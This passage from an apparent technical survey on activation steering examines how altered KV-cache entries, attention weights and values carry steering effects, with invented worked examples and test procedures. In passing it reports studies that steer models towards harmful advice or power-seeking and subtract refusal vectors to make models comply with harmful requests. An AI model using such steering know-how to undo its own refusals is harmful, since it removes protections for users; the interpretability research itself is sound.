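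Adding this one token made a substantial difference for tendencies such as giving harmful advice. To see which other positions mattered, Loos and Eberle replayed answers while extending the swapped part of the cache one token at a time. They computed the average KL from the resulting predictions to those of the original model (*D*ₒ) and of the fine-tuned model (*D*ᶠ), and combined the two into a score:

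score = *D*ₒ / (*D*ₒ + *D*ᶠ)

A score of 0 means the predictions match the original model, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned one. Most of the shift came from a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each turn begins and ends. This was especially clear for habits and tendencies in Qwen3.5-4B, where the score was between 0.02 and 0.17 when the original model was given the fine-tuned model's cache up to the end of the user's message. Almost all of the shift came from the nine template tokens around the start of the answer.

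Loos and Eberle point out a weakness in the score. It's 0.5 whether both KL values are 0.1 or both are 3, although in the second case the predictions resemble neither model. It's therefore better to report both KL values with the score.

Qwen3.5 also complicates the method. In 24 of its 32 attention layers, it keeps a fixed-size summary of all earlier tokens instead of separate keys and values for each one. An investigator can't edit a single position in these layers, so they have to save and restore the whole summary to build the four conditions.

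As with the edits from Belitsky and colleagues, the words already generated may cause much of the later change in the text. Once the original model has written a few words of German, it would probably continue in German even with a clean cache. To test whether the altered cache has a lasting effect, the investigator could force an English opening and measure how often the model switches to German.

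### Long conversations

If altered entries stay in the cache, their effects might build up over a conversation. According to Vitenko, *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) report a similar decline in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five topics through 20-turn conversations and kept the cache between turns. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck in repetition loops. With their own vectors, which remove variation unrelated to the topic, the share fell only from 93% to 80%. With a system prompt instruction and no steering, it fell from 91% to 71%.

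These results don't establish that the altered cache causes the decline. The earlier replies stay in the conversation as text, and a model that reads several repetitive replies is likely to write another. The vector is also still active in the latest turn. But the difference between the two kinds of vectors shows that keeping altered states in the cache doesn't always ruin a conversation.

To separate these causes, the investigator could stop after turn 10, rebuild the cache from the text so far without steering, and then continue with the same steering as before. If the replies became fluent again, the altered cache entries would be responsible. If the loops continued, the text or the active vector would be enough to cause them. Repeating the test with the vector switched off after the rebuild would distinguish between those two.

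*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) shows that errors in a cache can grow in this way. Two different models took turns answering questions in 50 conversations, and each received a translated version of the other's cache. With one pair of models, only 26% of fifth-turn answers contained the correct one after repeated translation, compared with 70% when the model read the conversation from text. These errors came from imperfect translation, which may affect a model differently from a steering vector.

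### Why the results differ

The table compares the interventions. The Xenos row refers to the ordinary difference-of-means vector.

| Study | Altered positions | Altered layers of the cache | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko | Paragraph breaks, about 1% of tokens | Last 8 of 28 | Vector as long as the hidden state | Hardly any change on identical words |
| Belitsky and colleagues | Last prompt token | All | Mean difference, scaled separately for keys and values | Longer answers, often in the intended style |
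| Loos and Eberle | Most of the prompt, or every token | All | Complete replacement | Habits transfer, most skills don't |
| Xenos and colleagues | Every generated token | Later layers | Chosen by a search | Fewer fluent replies on topic over 20 turns |

The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Vitenko held the words fixed, while the others mostly judged freely generated answers. In a freely generated answer, one changed word can affect everything after it, so the cache can have a small effect on most tokens and still have a large effect on the answer. If Belitsky and colleagues had replayed their edited answers with and without the edit, they might also have found a median ratio of 1.00, with a few large changes in the first words.

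If the effects on identical words differ, the density of edits can't fully explain the difference. Belitsky and colleagues edited a single position and still changed the answers a lot, while VERS edited about 24 positions in each answer. Density may still matter in long conversations, where steering at every token leaves few unmodified entries.

**Strength** also seems unlikely to explain much by itself, since a vector as long as the hidden state is a strong intervention. But its strength is hard to compare with that of a direct edit to the cache. Qwen3, like most current models, rescales the hidden state before computing keys and values, which limits how much a longer vector can change them but doesn't limit a direct edit. In one test, Belitsky and colleagues got the best accuracy by multiplying the mean difference in the values by about six.

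The choice of layer is a more plausible explanation. The vector in VERS leaves the cache entries of the first 20 layers unchanged. Belitsky and colleagues edited every layer, and *Knowledge Packs* found that editing only the middle third worked as well as editing all layers in a Qwen model and gave 92% of the effect in a Llama model. In Qwen3-1.7B, the middle third is roughly layers 10 to 19, which VERS leaves unchanged. Replaying the same texts with a vector added after layer 8 would test this explanation, though the vector would have to be built for that layer.

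The positions differ too, and this matters most for interventions on early tokens. Belitsky and colleagues found that their edits usually worked best at the token from which they had extracted the vectors, typically the last one in the prompt, and suggest that information collects at such tokens. Loos and Eberle also found a large effect at the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning may have made these positions more important than they are in an ordinary model, because they held the same tokens in every training example. Even so, the last prompt token is one of the positions with the best evidence for an effect through the cache. The result for paragraph breaks is therefore a poor guide to the effect of steering there, and the investigator should rerun the replay at the position that was steered.

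## Measuring how much later tokens attend to the altered positions

If a replay shows an effect through the cache, the next step is to find which layers and heads carry it. The two passes used to compute the KL also produce the attention weights. The basic quantity is the attention mass, the total weight that one head gives to the steered positions when it updates one later token.

Suppose again that the vector is active at positions 40 to 44, after layer 16 of 32, and that the answer runs to position 240. The measurement takes three steps:

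1. Save the attention weights of every head during both replays.
2. For each layer, head and position from 45 onwards, add up the five weights on positions 40 to 44.
3. Subtract the unsteered sum from the steered one.

With 32 heads per layer, this gives about 200,000 sums per replay. Fast attention software usually computes a head's output without storing the weights, so the investigator may have to switch to a slower version that returns them. Both replays should use the slower version, because the fast and slow versions round differently.

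As a check, the attention differences in layers 1 to 16 must be zero apart from rounding, because the replays are identical there. In layer 17, the later tokens still have the same queries in both replays, and only the keys and values at positions 40 to 44 differ. Any shift in attention in that layer therefore comes from the altered keys. From layer 18 on, the later tokens' hidden states differ too, so the cause of a shift is harder to identify.

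### What to compare the attention mass with

If a head spread its attention evenly over 200 positions, five of them would get 2.5% of it. The same five would get 10% from the token at position 50 and 2.1% from the token at position 239, so their share tends to fall over the course of the answer even if the head attends to all positions equally.

Real attention heads spread their attention very unevenly. Many give most of it to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, and much of the rest to the last few tokens. Suppose the first of 200 tokens gets 60%, the latest 20 get 30%, and the remaining 179 share 10%. Five ordinary tokens in the middle then get only 0.28% in total. If five steered tokens there get 1%, they are well below the uniform baseline of 2.5% but get more than three times as much attention as five ordinary ones. Just after the intervention, the uniform baseline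 is likely to make the effect of steering look too large, because the steered positions are among the latest tokens and would get a lot of attention anyway.

Neighbouring unsteered positions are a better comparison, since they are about as far from the later tokens as the steered positions are. This table gives invented values for one head, averaged over later tokens.

| Positions | Without the vector | With the vector | Change |
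|---|---|---|---|
| 35–39 | 1.2% | 1.1% | −0.1 |
| 40–44 (steered) | 4.0% | 6.5% | +2.5 |
| 45–49 | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 |

The altered positions get 6.5% of later tokens' attention in the steered run and 4.0% without the vector, so the vector accounts for only 2.5 points. The end of the prompt often holds template tokens that matter to the model even without steering, as Loos and Eberle found. An investigator who looked only at the steered run might credit the vector with the full 6.5%, which is several times what the neighbouring positions get.

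The neighbouring positions lost a little attention, which is expected on average because the weights sum to one and another position gained. If the neighbours had also gained 2.5 points, the later tokens would be attending more to that whole part of the text. The control used for the KL, random vectors of equal length, shows whether any disturbance of these keys would attract as much attention.

### What averaging over heads hides

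The model in this example has 1,024 heads. Suppose ten of them give the steered positions 80% of their attention and the rest give 1%. The average is 1.8%, which is below the uniform baseline. Changes can also cancel out. If 50 heads each gain ten percentage points and another 50 each lose ten, the average stays the same.

Heads in real models do differ this much. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, reports that in Llama3-8B-Instruct the first head of layer 32 gives a large share of its attention to the sink, while the first head of layer 1 gives it little.

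It's better to plot the whole distribution of changes across heads and list the heads with the largest changes. The largest of 1,024 noisy changes will look impressive by chance, so the investigator should use half of the prompts to pick the heads and the other half to measure their changes.

Averaging over later tokens causes the same problem, because a head might attend to the steered positions only at the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. Measuring the attention mass separately at the tokens with the highest KL would reveal this.

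### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) made the phenomenon widely known. It compares two models with 160 million parameters, one of which was trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. On long streams of text, the ordinary model needed several initial tokens to keep its predictions stable, while the other model concentrated its attention on the dedicated token.

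*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews over 200 studies and defines a sink as a token that gets an extreme share of attention but carries little information. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights have to sum to one, so even when nothing in the text is relevant, the attention must go somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place for it.

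Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by training models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to one, and no sinks appeared. They also looked for sinks in existing models by counting the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In texts of 64 tokens, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL did so.

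Attention sinks are most misleading when the intervention is at the start of the sequence, as when Subramani and colleagues steered GPT-2 at the first time step. High attention to that position would be weak evidence that the steering vector had attracted it, because the first token usually gets that much anyway. The difference in attention between the two replays is also hard to interpret, because a head that already puts 95% of its attention there can add at most five percentage points.

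The vector may act differently at a sink. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state becomes far longer than any other from about the second layer. The model rescales hidden states before computing keys and values, so adding a vector of ordinary length there would probably change that token's keys and values very little. A much longer vector could destroy the sink. Most heads would then spread a large share of their attention over other tokens, and the output might change a lot for reasons unrelated to what the vector represents. Long random vectors would have a similar effect.

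With a 40-token prompt, the first tokens of a chat model's answer are far from the start of the sequence. But Su and colleagues report that delimiters and words with little meaning can also be sinks, and a prompt often ends in such tokens. Repetition can also create sinks. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), a word repeated many times gets about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of a normal sentence. If a steered answer gets stuck in a loop, the repeated tokens may draw attention away from the steered positions.

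### Changed values and changed weights

Write *w*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ for the weight and value of position *j* without the vector, and *w*′ⱼ and *v*′ⱼ for the same quantities with it. The change in a head's output is Σⱼ *w*′ⱼ*v*′ⱼ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. Subtracting and adding Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*′ⱼ splits it in two:

change = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*v*′ⱼ − *v*ⱼ) + Σⱼ (*w*′ⱼ − *w*ⱼ)*v*′ⱼ

The first sum is the effect of changing the values while keeping the old attention weights, and the second is the effect of then changing the weights, using the new values. Attention mass is relevant to both sums but doesn't measure either.

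In this invented example from layer 17, the steering vector acts only at position 40, and each value is a single number instead of a vector. Steering raises the value at position 40 from 1 to 5 and its attention weight from 5% to 8%. The other weights shrink in proportion.

| Position | Without the vector (weight × value) | With the vector (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.060 | 0.581 × 0.1 = 0.058 |
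| 40 (steered) | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 | 0.08 × 5 = 0.400 |
| All others | 0.35 × 1 = 0.350 | 0.339 × 1 = 0.339 |
| Output | 0.460 | 0.797 |

The output rises by 0.337. The changed value accounts for 0.05 × 4, or 0.20, and the changed weights account for the other 0.137. The altered position gets only 5% of the attention while the sink gets 60%, but the changed value shifts the output by more than three times the sink's entire contribution.

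A sink has little effect because its value is close to zero, but an intervention at that position could change that value, so sinks can't be ignored. If the vector had raised the sink's value by 4 instead, the output would have risen by 0.60 × 4, or 2.4.

The split also depends on the order. If we change the weights first, at the old values, they account for only 0.017, and the changed value then accounts for 0.32, compared with 0.20 when we change it first. The difference of 0.12 is an interaction, since the extra three points of attention matter mostly because they fall on a value that has grown by 4. It's clearest to report three numbers: 0.20 for the value alone, 0.017 for the weights alone and 0.12 for the interaction.

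From layer 18 on, the values at later positions have changed too, so the investigator should split the first sum into steered and unsteered positions. The unsteered part shows how much of the effect is indirect.

### Weighting attention by the values

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed a measure that takes the values into account. A head sums its weighted values, and an output matrix converts the sum into a vector that the model adds to the hidden state. Applying the matrix to each value before summing gives the same vector, so the vector can be split into one contribution per position. The contribution of position *j* is *w*ⱼ*f*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is its attention weight and *f*ⱼ is its value after the output matrix. Value-weighted attention is the length of this contribution, ‖*w*ⱼ*f*ⱼ‖.

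Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. Commas, full stops and the special tokens that mark the start and the boundaries of a passage got very large attention weights, but their contributions were mostly small. For the boundary marker, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of *f*ⱼ was −0.69, so the more a head attended to it, the less each unit of attention tended to contribute. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. This may explain an earlier finding they cite, that changing the attention on the boundary marker hardly affected BERT's predictions.

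To study steering, it's better to measure the change in each contribution, ‖*w*′ⱼ*f*′ⱼ − *w*ⱼ*f*ⱼ‖. In the layer 17 example, if the output matrix leaves lengths unchanged, the change is 0.35 for the steered position and 0.002 for the sink. For several steered positions, the investigator should add the changes as vectors before taking the length, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

Current models also have short value vectors at the sink, but not as close to zero as the no-effect explanation might suggest. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one, so 60% attention on the sink contributes about as much as 3–18% on an ordinary token. The sink's value vector also tended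 to point slightly away from the others, with a median cosine of −0.1 to −0.2.

They then classified heads by the position that most often makes the largest value-weighted contribution. In 6–17% of heads, it was the current token. The other heads were either dominated by the sink or had no consistent top contributor, and which of these two types was more common depended on the model. So in some models, the sink often remains the largest contributor even after the correction. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. It seems safest to measure the sink's contribution in the model under study instead of assuming that it's negligible.

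Value-weighted attention measures the length of a contribution, but not whether later layers use it. A short vector in a direction that controls refusal may matter more than a long one in a direction that later layers don't use. Testing whether a contribution is used requires an intervention, such as attention knockout or frozen attention.

### One altered token in place of an added one

Zhu and Zhu's theorem about replacing a prompt token shows the combined effect that changing one key and one value can have. Suppose that, before a head scales its weights to sum to one, the last prompt token has a weight of 1, an extra prompt token would have 3, and all other tokens have 16 in total. With the extra token present, the last prompt token gets 5% of the attention, the extra one 15% and the others 80%.

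To get the same output without the extra token, both the weight and the value of the last prompt token must change. Its weight must rise from 1 to 4, which gives it 20% of the attention. Its new value must be one quarter of its original value plus three quarters of the extra token's value.

Moving the hidden state three quarters of the way towards that of the extra token matches the value, because the value changes in proportion to the move. But this also changes the key, usually by the wrong amount, so the vector needs a second component that corrects the attention score without affecting the value. The theorem therefore requires a direction in the hidden state that changes the score for the current query but that the head's value matrix maps to zero.

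This condition is easy to meet for a single head. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the value has 128, the value matrix maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero, and only one of them has to affect the score. A vector that works for every head in a layer at once is much harder to find, and Zhu and Zhu note that one may not exist.

The construction also fits only one query, while an early intervention has to influence many later tokens with different queries. The match still holds for a new query if the extra token's score relative to the original token and the amount by which steering raises the score both stay the same. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the new query's distance from the nearest query that does match.

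Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B with 100 examples. They fitted a vector at four positions to imitate four prompt tokens for a reference query, then changed the query. The error was very small at the reference query and grew as the query moved further from it, even though the real model includes normalization and position encoding, which the theory leaves out. Errors also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered positions. One vector may therefore imitate a prompt well for some later tokens and badly for others.

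They also tested their formula for how strong a vector at one position must be to match a weaker one at many positions. The formula covers only the value part of the split. They compared against a vector at 128 positions with a strength of 0.1. Of the strengths they tried at a single position, the predicted one gave the smallest average error in the attention output.

These vectors were built to match a prompt, unlike most steering vectors. In a test on safety prompts, an ordinary difference-of-means vector pointed partly in the same direction as the constructed one at every layer tested. Ordinary steering therefore plausibly works a little like an added instruction, but the evidence covers only attention outputs in one model and doesn't show whether the similarity explains any behaviour.

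### When steering moves attention off important tokens

When the steered positions gain attention, other tokens lose it, but the attention mass on the steered positions doesn't show which ones. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured this loss in *Don't Lose Focus*.

For each head, they took the smallest set of tokens that together got 80% of the attention without steering, and called it the focus set. In texts of about 250 tokens, it usually had fewer than 30. They then measured how much the focus set's share of attention changed under steering:

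Δ*M* = Σⱼ *w*′ⱼ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ, summed over the focus set

One study applied a vector for power-seeking to ordinary prompts, such as maths and reading questions, in LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured the change in the focus set's share of attention, where a negative value means that attention has moved to less important tokens. Across all heads and generated tokens, the share fell by at least 0.10 in 31% of cases and by at least 0.25 in 10%.

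The measure is somewhat biased towards finding a loss of attention. The focus set holds the tokens that got the most attention without steering, so almost any disturbance, probably including random vectors, would tend to lower its share. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside results from random vectors as a control.

Luo and colleagues provide other evidence that the shift matters. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes the components of the steering vector that move attention off the focus set, in the 20% of heads most prone to this shift. With SKOP, the share of cases with a loss of at least 0.10 fell from 31% to 10%. On 100 grade-school maths questions, with a somewhat stronger power-seeking vector, ordinary steering lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, while SKOP lowered it only to 70%, with almost the same power-seeking score.

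The errors fit the explanation too. In 11% of its answers, the steered model wrongly answered that the question lacked information it had given. For example, when asked about the tip on a $15 pizza order, it answered that the cost of the pizza wasn't provided. With SKOP, this happened in 1% of answers.

SKOP also makes the vectors shorter, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors by the same amount without removing the harmful components. The steering effect was nearly the same as with SKOP, but average accuracy on two benchmarks was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP. The direction of the removed components therefore matters, not only their size.

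However, these experiments altered the queries of current tokens at every step, and a changed query can raise or lower the score of every earlier token. Early-only steering instead alters the stored keys and values of a few old tokens. In the first layer that reads an altered cache entry, only the scores of the steered positions change. Their share of attention can grow or shrink, but the other tokens keep the same proportions among themselves. Attention can't move from a price in the question to an unimportant comma until a later layer, where the queries have changed as well.

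Early-only steering can also shift attention in a way that steering every position doesn't. Luo and colleagues show that if the same vector is added to every key, all of a query's scores change by the same amount, so its attention weights stay the same. In the earlier example, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, adding 1 to all three leaves the first position's share at 79%, but adding 1 to only the first score raises it to 91%. In most current models the cancellation is only approximate, because they rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position. Still, attention shifts measured while steering every position may poorly predict those caused by adding the same vector at a few positions.

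The focus-set measure still works for early-only steering if the investigator tracks where the lost attention goes. Suppose that at some later token the focus set loses 3 points of attention, and the steered positions, which are outside the set, gain 2.5. Most of the lost attention then went directly to the altered entries. If the steered positions gain only 0.2, the cause is more likely a change in the later tokens' own queries, and measuring only the attention on the steered positions would have missed nearly all of the shift.

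## Testing whether attention carries the effect

Even if later tokens attend to positions 40 to 44 much more in the steered replay than in the unsteered one, the extra attention may have little to do with the change in their predictions. To find out, the investigator has to change what the heads attend to, or what they receive, and see whether the KL changes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

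In 2019, researchers argued over how well attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied models built on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer averaged these states, and the model made its prediction from the average.

If attention explains a prediction, removing the words with the most attention should change the prediction most. Jain and Wallace found only a weak relationship, with a rank correlation between about 0.3 and 0.45 on most of their text-classification datasets.

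"Attention is not Explanation" then changed the attention weights and kept the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, and a search often found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model predicted a negative review with equal confidence. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. When the patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words indicated the diagnosis.

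In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that some of these tasks hardly needed attention. Giving every word the same attention weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model does just as well with equal weights, we learn little about attention in general by shuffling them.

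Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without asking whether a trained model would ever produce them. They therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention. This worked on all four datasets they tried, but the alternative weights were usually less informative. A simpler network that processes each word without its context scored 0.905 on film reviews when given the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. So the original weights contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could lead to the same prediction.

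Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. Finding out why steering works requires a faithful explanation.

These results don't transfer directly to text generation, which neither paper tested. A language model has dozens of attention layers, and its output is a distribution over a large vocabulary, so two different sets of attention weights are less likely to give the same output by chance.

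Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was a poor guide because each BiLSTM state mixes information from many words. In simpler models whose states each describe one word, attention agreed much better with the other measures of importance. This problem is worse in a transformer language model, which mixes information between positions in every layer. A head can therefore pick up the effect of steering without attending to any steered position.

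*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods instead of attention for finding out which input tokens matter. These methods score each token by its influence on the output, often using gradients. In a replay, though, the tokens are identical with and without the vector, so a score for the token "Sorry" doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the altered state stored at its position. Intervening on the stored state tests the state's effect more directly.

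### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout to study how two GPT models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The method stops one position from attending to another by setting the score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero, in every head across a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

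To apply this to a vector that is active at positions 40 to 44 after layer 16, the investigator takes four steps:

1. Replay the same text with and without the vector, and compute the KL from position 45 onwards.
2. Repeat both replays, but block later positions from attending to positions 40 to 44 in a few neighbouring layers.
3. Compute the KL between the two blocked replays.
4. Move the window to other layers and repeat.

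If the KL falls sharply for one window of layers, later tokens probably pick up the effect in those layers. In this invented example, the text is a helpful answer, and the vector makes the model more likely to break it off at position 100.

| Positions that can't attend to 40–44 | Layers | KL at position 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.51 |
| 45 onwards | 17–20 | 0.45 |
| 45 onwards | 21–24 | 0.12 |
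| 45 onwards | 25–32 | 0.48 |
| Only 100 | 17–32 | 0.30 |
| 45 onwards | 17–32 | 0 |

Most of the effect depends on attention in layers 21 to 24. Blocking only position 100 from attending to the steered positions still leaves a KL of 0.30, so much of the effect can also arrive through the positions in between.

The last row has to be zero, because the two replays are identical if no later position can attend to positions 40 to 44 in any layer after the one where the vector is added. A full knockout is therefore a good check on the code, but it can't test whether the cache route depends on attention, because that route always does. The open questions are which layers and positions the effect passes through, and whether it depends on changed attention weights or changed values.

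Every window is worth testing, because it's hard to guess which layers matter. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used knockout on Laya, a model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one version of Laya chose the wrong option that now had the correct name 67% of the time. Blocking each option's marker token from attending to the option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%. The researchers had predicted beforehand that the name would matter in the first third of the network.

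### Restoring clean keys and values

A second test leaves attention unblocked and replaces the altered cache entries with clean ones. This is a form of activation patching, which means copying internal states from one run into another to test whether they carry an effect. Because the keys and values are separate, the investigator can restore either or both:

1. Process the text up to position 44 with and without the vector, and save both caches.
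2. Build two mixed caches for positions 40 to 44, one with clean keys and altered values and the other with altered keys and clean values.
3. Process the rest of the text from each of the four caches, with the vector off.
4. Compare the predictions at every later position.

If only the keys are restored, later tokens attend to a steered position as they would without the vector, but its altered value still contributes to the output. Restoring only the values returns the position's ordinary content, though later tokens may attend to it more or less than usual. Restoring both should reproduce the unsteered replay exactly.

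Restoring the keys doesn't keep all the attention weights the same, because the altered values still change later tokens' queries and keys from the next layer on. A third test therefore freezes the attention weights. The investigator saves every head's weights from position 45 onwards in the unsteered replay, then uses them in the steered replay in place of the ones the model would compute. The values can still change, as can everything the model computes from them.

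Suppose the model in the invented example breaks off the helpful answer by writing "However" at position 100. The vector raises the probability of this word from 0.10 to 0.50, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

| Keys at 40–44 | Values at 40–44 | Attention weights | Probability of "However" | KL(result‖base) | KL(steered‖result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | Free | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
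| Clean | Altered | Free | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Altered | Clean | Free | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| Clean | Clean | Free | 0.10 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Altered | Altered | Frozen | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The altered values alone produce most of the effect, and the altered keys do very little. If the results in the second and third rows were swapped, the vector would work mainly by changing how much attention the steered positions get. If neither the keys nor the values had much effect alone, the full effect would depend on extra attention to a changed value. This is the same interaction as in the split into value and weight changes, except that here the effects can build up across layers.

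Freezing the weights lowers the probability to 0.38, slightly below the 0.42 with clean keys. The difference suggests that later tokens also change how they attend to one another, and that this slightly raises the probability.

Both KL columns are necessary because a partly restored cache could move the predictions as far from the unsteered ones as steering does, but in a different direction. KL(steered‖result) is low when the cached values are altered, which shows that those predictions are close to the steered ones.

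The share of the effect that remains also depends on how it is measured. With frozen attention weights, the probability of "However" rises by 0.28 instead of 0.40, so 70% of the effect remains. The share is 54% when measured by KL(result‖base) and 78% in log-odds. A claim that attention shifts account for some percentage of steering therefore means little without the measure.

### Frozen attention in refusal steering

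Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, ran the frozen-attention test on refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added the vector at every token to make the models refuse 100 harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them comply with 100 harmful ones. At each generation step, they ran the model once without steering, saved its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run.

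They also blocked the vector's influence on other parts of the model. In one condition, they froze the values instead of the weights. In another, they removed only the vector's direct effect on the values, which could still change through its effect on earlier layers. They removed the vector's direct effect on the MLPs, the small networks that process each position separately, in the same way. The table shows how much less successful steering became, averaged over the three models and both kinds of request.

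| What they removed | Average loss (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| All changes in values | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 | 23–76 |

For these vectors, changes in attention weights matter much less than changes in values and in the MLPs. With only 100 requests per test, a loss of 3 points could easily be noise, but the gap between 8.8 and 64 is too large for that. The losses overlap, so they can't be read as separate shares of the effect.

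Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a second method, which used gradients to estimate how much each connection inside the model contributes to steering. Almost none of the strongest connections led into queries or keys. The researchers also calculated what the vector adds to the output of individual heads regardless of the text, and which words this favours. In Gemma, the addition to one head's output consistently favoured words similar to "forbidden".

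This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' argument that steering must redirect attention to be effective. But they add their vectors to queries, which can influence the output only through attention weights. Cheng and colleagues add theirs to the residual stream, from which the vector also reaches the values and the MLPs, so both results can be correct for their own kind of steering.

Neither answers the question for early-only steering, because both concern vectors that act at many tokens. When every token is steered, the current token's hidden state already contains the vector, so the MLPs can respond to it without attention to earlier positions. In an early-only run, the vector can affect a later token only through attention.

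The models also generated their own answers in the frozen-attention test. The saved attention weights came from running the model without steering on the answer generated so far with steering, so they still reflected any words the vector had caused. If steering changed the opening from a refusal to "Sure", the model with frozen attention could still attend to "Sure" and continue from it. The 8.8-point loss may therefore not reflect attention shifts that affect later predictions without changing whether the answer counts as a refusal. Replaying a fixed text with frozen attention weights and measuring the KL at each token would detect those shifts.

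### Steering one layer before the end

Sinii and colleagues tested a simpler case with the maths vectors they had trained by reinforcement learning. They added one after the second-to-last layer. Only the last layer then processed it, so they could control which parts of that layer the vector reached.

In one condition, the steering vector was added to the residual stream between the last layer's attention and its MLP, so attention ran on the unsteered hidden state. This kept over half of the accuracy gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama3.1-8B-It. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the vector to pass through attention.

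In Qwen, the vector was then added to one part of the attention step at a time. Adding it to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the full gain. In Llama, no single head or projection did this, which suggests that several heads work together. But in both models, a new vector trained to act just after attention did as well as the original, so even the part of the effect that went through attention may not have needed it.

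A value can carry the effect without any change in attention because the weights of a head sum to one. If steering adds the same vector *u* to the value at every position, the output of the head becomes

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ + *u*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + *u*

The head adds all of *u* no matter which positions it attends to. This is only approximately true, because the model rescales each hidden state before computing the values.

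With early-only steering, only the steered positions have *u* in their values, so a later token receives *u* multiplied by the attention mass on those positions. In the earlier example of one head, this mass was 4.0% without the vector and 6.5% with it. The head would add 0.065*u* in the steered run and 0.040*u* with frozen weights, which is 38% less. With *u* at every position, freezing the weights would not change the amount added in this calculation.

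Freezing attention could therefore weaken the effect of an early-only vector by much more than the 8.8 points seen in the refusal experiment. It could also strengthen the effect, since altered keys may attract less attention and freezing the weights would prevent that drop. Running the frozen-attention test with the vector active only at the first few positions would show which happens, but none of these experiments included that test.

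### Blocking attention to one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, combined attention knockout with per-token KL to study reasoning. They took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had written for 10 hard maths problems. For each sentence, they stopped all later tokens from attending to it in every layer and head. They then computed the KL between the predictions with and without the block, and averaged its logarithm over each later sentence.

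They compared the results with a method based on rollouts. The model wrote 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it and replaced it. They left out replacements that were similar in meaning to the original sentence, then estimated how much more often the content of each later sentence appeared when the original was present.

The two methods agreed only modestly. The rank correlation between them was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, with an average of 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

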